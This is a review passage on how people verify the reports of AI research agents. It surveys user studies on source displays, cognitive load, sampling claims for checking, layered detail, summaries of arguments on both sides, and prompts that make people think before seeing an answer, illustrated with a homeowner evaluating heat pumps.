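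In one study, 15 frequent users rated the system 4.8 out of 5 for making the research process clear, 4.4 for letting them steer it and 4.3 for tracing. Three wanted faster tracing. The researchers didn't have users try a comparison display or measure whether they found more errors. High ratings are weak evidence that they did, because participants in Microsoft's third study became more confident without catching more errors.

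*ResearStudio* (2025) describes more direct control over sources. Its users can accept or reject each search result, or ask the agent to explore it further. The homeowner could reject a manufacturer's brochure before it influenced later searches. But she would have to stay at her screen, and many people use an agent so they can do something else.

### Showing what the agent left out

Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know what the agent had not found or used, as well as the steps it had taken. One participant ranked the specification first because it was the only summary that showed what the agent could not find. The other two summaries had made the result look more certain than it was. Another participant complained that citations forced users to follow the agent's path, so they "cannot validate by other sources". In the last study, three people wondered whether the agent had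 missed more legitimate sources. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

A user should respond differently to a failed search than to a contradiction. If the agent found no trials in cold regions, the homeowner might search in Finnish, but if it found one in which bills rose, she would want to read it. The final Microsoft interface distinguished these cases with its yellow and red symbols, but the researchers did not test that feature on its own. They suggest that future displays could also summarize dead ends.

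No published experiment appears to have shown users an agent's discarded sources, or its reasons for rejecting them, and measured whether they found more errors. Some agents already keep such records. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that logs each document it discards, along with the reason, and can tell the user which parts of the question it failed to resolve. The paper also argues that a report should mark each source that the agent read only as an abstract. *ReviewPilot* (2026) presents an agent for systematic reviews that draws a PRISMA diagram. In one run, the diagram showed 3,000 initial records, 1,341 included studies, and the number excluded for each reason.

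*EvidenceLens* (2026) proposes a table of claims and evidence for checking answers about financial reports, and suggests testing whether people find unsupported claims and contradictory evidence faster with the table than with citations. This is close to the missing experiment, but it would cover only the evidence shown in the table, not the sources an agent chose to leave out.

The closest completed experiment concerns choices in data analysis. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people with some statistical training the results of an AI data analyst. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Several defensible methods of analysis gave results that ranged from negative to positive. Each participant saw a single, extreme result for one question, and three or nine results from different methods for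 another.

The researchers measured how far people moved from their earlier belief towards the extreme result, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Seeing the alternatives reduced this movement by 0.28 on average, and people's final beliefs were closer to the middle of the results. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific change to the method, which suggests that a homeowner who sees only the cited trials may not think to ask about the others.

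Experts had judged every method in the experiment to be defensible, and the single result was always extreme, so people were right to move away from it. But an agent may have discarded a trial because the trial was bad. Showing that trial to the user could make a sound conclusion look doubtful, or give her an excuse to believe what she already preferred. One participant in the experiment chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

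A fair test would therefore need some reports in which the agent left out a sound trial that changes the answer, and others in which it rejected a flawed trial for a good reason. The display would help only if people trusted the first kind less without losing trust in the second.

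## How much detail can a user take in?

Displaying discarded sources would lengthen a report that may already contain dozens of claims. Each addition could help the homeowner find an error, but reading it leaves her less time for everything else. The mental effort that a task or display demands is called cognitive load.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) separates the load that comes from difficult material, the load that a poor presentation adds, and the effort people put into understanding. For a homeowner, two trials from different climates are hard to compare in any format. A list of sixty web addresses makes the comparison harder because she has to find the trials first. Working out whether the trials apply to her own house also takes effort, but that effort is useful because she wanted to see them for that purpose.

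Researchers often measure load with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers can combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. They also record how long people take and how many mistakes they make. Any of these measures can mislead on its own. A user who finishes quickly may have understood the display or given up on it, and one who reports little effort may have overlooked a warning.

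### Can more detail make judgment worse?

The best evidence that extra detail can make people worse at correcting a model's mistakes comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The model priced a few unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high. In most of the experiments, people who saw the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who didn't.

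In the last experiment, a note told some participants that these apartments were unusual, and for them, seeing the formula did almost no harm. The formula had probably distracted people from the odd layout, although the researchers didn't measure mental load directly. A long trace could distract the homeowner in the same way. She might follow the agent through eighty searches and not notice that the main trial it relied on measured new apartments.

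Explanations don't always add load, though. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with an optimization program, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations didn't raise overall load, and mental demand fell, from 64 to 59 out of 100 for one format. Practice may account for some of the drop.

### Does the benefit rise and then fall?

If some detail helps and too much harms, there should be a best amount. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, built a mathematical theory of this idea. It describes a person's sense of control over a decision, which fluctuates at random but on average grows or shrinks at this rate:

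0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

Here I is the amount of information shown, from 0 to 5. The user's sense of control rises when I is below about 1.5 and falls when it is above that. If it falls far enough, the user stops using the AI. People with more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind) keep using it longer. In a second formula, the quality of decisions rises with information and then falls.

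The theory could explain why the same explanation helps a fresh user and overwhelms a tired one. But Margondai and Mouloua assumed the rise and fall when they wrote the formulas. Their "validation" simulates those same formulas, so it tests the mathematics and not how people behave. The mathematics is also hard to follow in places. The paper's results put the best amount of information at 2, but its formula for quality, 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²), peaks at about 3.5. The prediction that people will disengage after about 25 minutes of very detailed explanation is untested.

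The paper cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as evidence for the curve, but that study didn't compare increasing amounts of explanation and reports no such curve.

An older experiment did find a rise and fall as people saw more detail, but it measured trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course whose classmates had graded their essays. Some saw only their final grade, some also read how software had adjusted it, and some saw the original grades as well. Among those who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust in the three groups was 3.0, 3.7 and 2.8 out of 6. Trust didn't clearly change among the others. The experiment can't show which amount of detail led to the best judgments, since people who saw the original grades may have had good reason to trust the process less.

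### When the number of citations grows

The effect of extra sources may depend on where they appear. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu compared the four source layouts from their earlier experiment. They had 372 people research a disputed policy with a chatbot and write a short essay. GPT-5.1 scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources and weighed evidence.

With no citations shown, the sidebar was associated with a score 0.36 points lower than the collapsible list, but each citation the chatbot showed shifted the difference by 0.02 points in the sidebar's favor. The two would score the same at 18 citations. People saw about 26 on average over the whole conversation, which would put the sidebar 0.16 points ahead. He and Liu suggest the sidebar serves as an external memory, so people don't have to keep track of many sources in their heads.

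The figure of 18 is very rough, because rounding alone could put it anywhere from 14 to 24. He and Liu also didn't assign the number of citations at random. People who asked more questions probably received more citations, and they may have been better at using a sidebar. The scores come from a language model, which might give higher scores to essays that mention many sources, even if the writer hadn't thought about them.

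With hover cards, people reported more workload as citations increased, compared with the list. This makes sense because users have to open the cards one at a time and remember their contents. But this is one of 21 such comparisons of people's ratings, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

### Raw reasoning and tidier versions

An agent's raw reasoning seems to be a poor explanation for most users. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had four groups of 25 people rate different explanations of the same answers on 5-point scales. Participants rated the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 as the most demanding and the least interpretable. They rated its mental demand at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries of under 100 words, and their frustration at 4.58, compared with 2.04.

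These ratings don't show whether people could find errors, and an explanation that people like can be harder to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some examples. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms. The examples averaged only about four steps, so plain reasoning might lose this advantage in a long trace.

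### How many claims should a user check?

If a report makes sixty claims and the homeowner needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take two hours, and even that may be optimistic. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checking articles spent 24.3 minutes on average and reached six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. At that rate, sixty claims would take four hours. *DeepFact* (2026) warns that some claims in research reports could take hours each, even for specialists in a field close to the topic.

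She could check a random sample instead. If one citation in ten is wrong, each check has a 90% chance of finding no error, so the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the chance that her sample includes a particular one of the sixty claims.

| Random checks | Time | Finds at least one error | Includes a particular claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 41% | 8% |
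| 10 | 20 minutes | 65% | 17% |
| 22 | 44 minutes | 90% | 37% |

These figures hold if she recognizes every error she checks. If she notices only half, she will find at least one error in ten checks 40% of the time.

A user who checks ten citations and finds no errors can be only mildly reassured, because a report with one wrong citation in five would still pass 11% of the time. She may not learn much from finding an error either. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 23% of even the best model's citations failed the factual check. At that rate, ten checks would find at least one failure in 93% of reports, including many whose conclusions are right.

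### Finding the claims that matter

The homeowner would do better to start with the claims that could change the conclusion. Suppose the report says a heat pump would lower her bills because it gives three units of heat per unit of electricity. Electricity costs three times as much as gas, and her gas boiler is 90% efficient. If a unit of gas costs 1, a unit of heat costs 1.11 from the boiler and 1.00 from the heat pump, so she would save 10%. But if the heat pump gives only 2.5 units of heat in her climate, its heat costs 1.20 and her bill rises by 8%.

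The conclusion reverses when the heat pump's efficiency falls below 2.7, so she should check the efficiency and the two energy prices first. The claim that installation takes three days could be wrong without affecting her bills. An agent could do this calculation for her and list the claims to check first.

Experts already choose what to check in a similar way. The peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) didn't have time to check every citation, so they focused on important claims, such as those that established a gap in earlier research. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes directing human checks towards research that is uncertain, consequential or neglected.

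The apartment experiment suggests that pointing people to the right place works, but the researchers in that experiment knew which apartments were unusual. An agent that has misjudged a trial may not flag it for checking. An automated auditor could list the claims to check instead, but it can also miss errors, so the homeowner could spend most of her time on the listed claims and check a few others at random. Neither kind of check would reveal a trial that the report never mentions.

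### Detail on demand

Designers often propose showing a short version first and letting users open more detail. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applied this idea to intelligent systems, arguing that people explain themselves to each other only when the situation calls for it. A heat pump report might first show the conclusion and the claims it depends on, then the passage behind each claim, then the full page and the log. The final Microsoft interface and HANSEL both let users open the full list of steps.

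Some evidence suggests that showing detail in layers helps. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that unfold to show excerpts, whether the evidence supports the claim, and the further sources behind it. People's revisions of the claims suggested that they had taken in more information than with a simpler display. *VArify* (2026) describes a layered system for food scientists but leaves open whether the layers reduce the work of checking or only move it elsewhere.

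When detail is split into layers, users see only the layers they open, and they may have no reason to open the right one. Omissions are hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), contradictions in a model's reasoning raised the odds that people noticed a flaw about 13-fold and invented facts raised them about 12-fold, but omissions raised them only about fourfold. If a trial in which bills rose appears only in the third layer, many users will never learn about it. The first layer should mention any evidence that could reverse the conclusion, even if the details are further down.

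### Summaries of disagreement

A report could also summarize the case for and against its conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high-school graduates, who judged AI answers to exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy.

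| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

Arguments for the answer mostly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Arguments on both sides helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. When people saw arguments on both sides, 40.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 47.3% when they saw the answer alone. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with arguments on both sides, the same as with raw reasoning.

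A summary of disagreement can hide how strong the evidence is on each side. If it has one paragraph on six field trials and another on a sales brochure, the user may think the evidence is evenly split. The summary should include the number and kind of independent sources that support each side.

### Prompts that make people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to change how people use an AI's advice rather than the advice itself. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but sometimes misidentified the ingredient. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to ask for it, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. These last three designs are called cognitive forcing functions.

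The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped a lot, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. People found the system more complex with the forcing designs, but they didn't find the task harder. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company might be reluctant to use those designs.

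The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, they and others identified the right ingredient more often, but only they clearly improved at choosing the best replacement. This trait may not matter in every task, since *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found no difference in accuracy or load between people who scored high and low on the trait.

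A later study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), is closer to research agents because it involved plans. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some were asked to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some to do both, and some got no prompt. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked about changes, but neither group differed clearly from people with no prompt. The prompts didn't change the mental load people reported.

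A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, made the assumptions prompt look worse than no prompt. But it also reversed the effect of the tasks, making faulty drafts look easier to judge than sound ones. The researchers may have coded right and wrong judgments backwards, in which case the corrected analysis would favour the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the prompt.

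A prompt could have the homeowner enter how much she expects to save before she sees the agent's estimate. A large difference between the two would give her a reason to look closer. This takes some time and briefly delays the answer. A prompt about particular steps can also draw her attention away from the steps it doesn't mention. In the test by Ghosh and colleagues, a language model wrote the questions about assumptions.

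### Different views for different readers

A product could also give lay readers a short report and professionals the full record. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes research in which novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Palod and colleagues similarly found that reasoning traces or their summaries helped people most with familiar problems, while arguments on both sides helped most with unfamiliar ones.

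However, it is hard to decide who counts as a professional. In *DeepFact*, specialists in one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking reports on another. Job titles are therefore a poor way to decide how much detail to show, since a heating engineer might need the full record of a report on heat pumps and the short version of one on tax credits.

The lay view hides search queries, study methods and most of the rejected sources. If the homeowner can't see what kind of houses a trial measured, she can't use what she knows about her own. In the professional view, an important warning is easy to miss among hundreds of log entries. Margondai and Mouloua's theory implies showing less to people with less working memory, and they ask whether that would be fair. A product could avoid that problem by choosing only which view opens first and letting every reader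 switch to the other.
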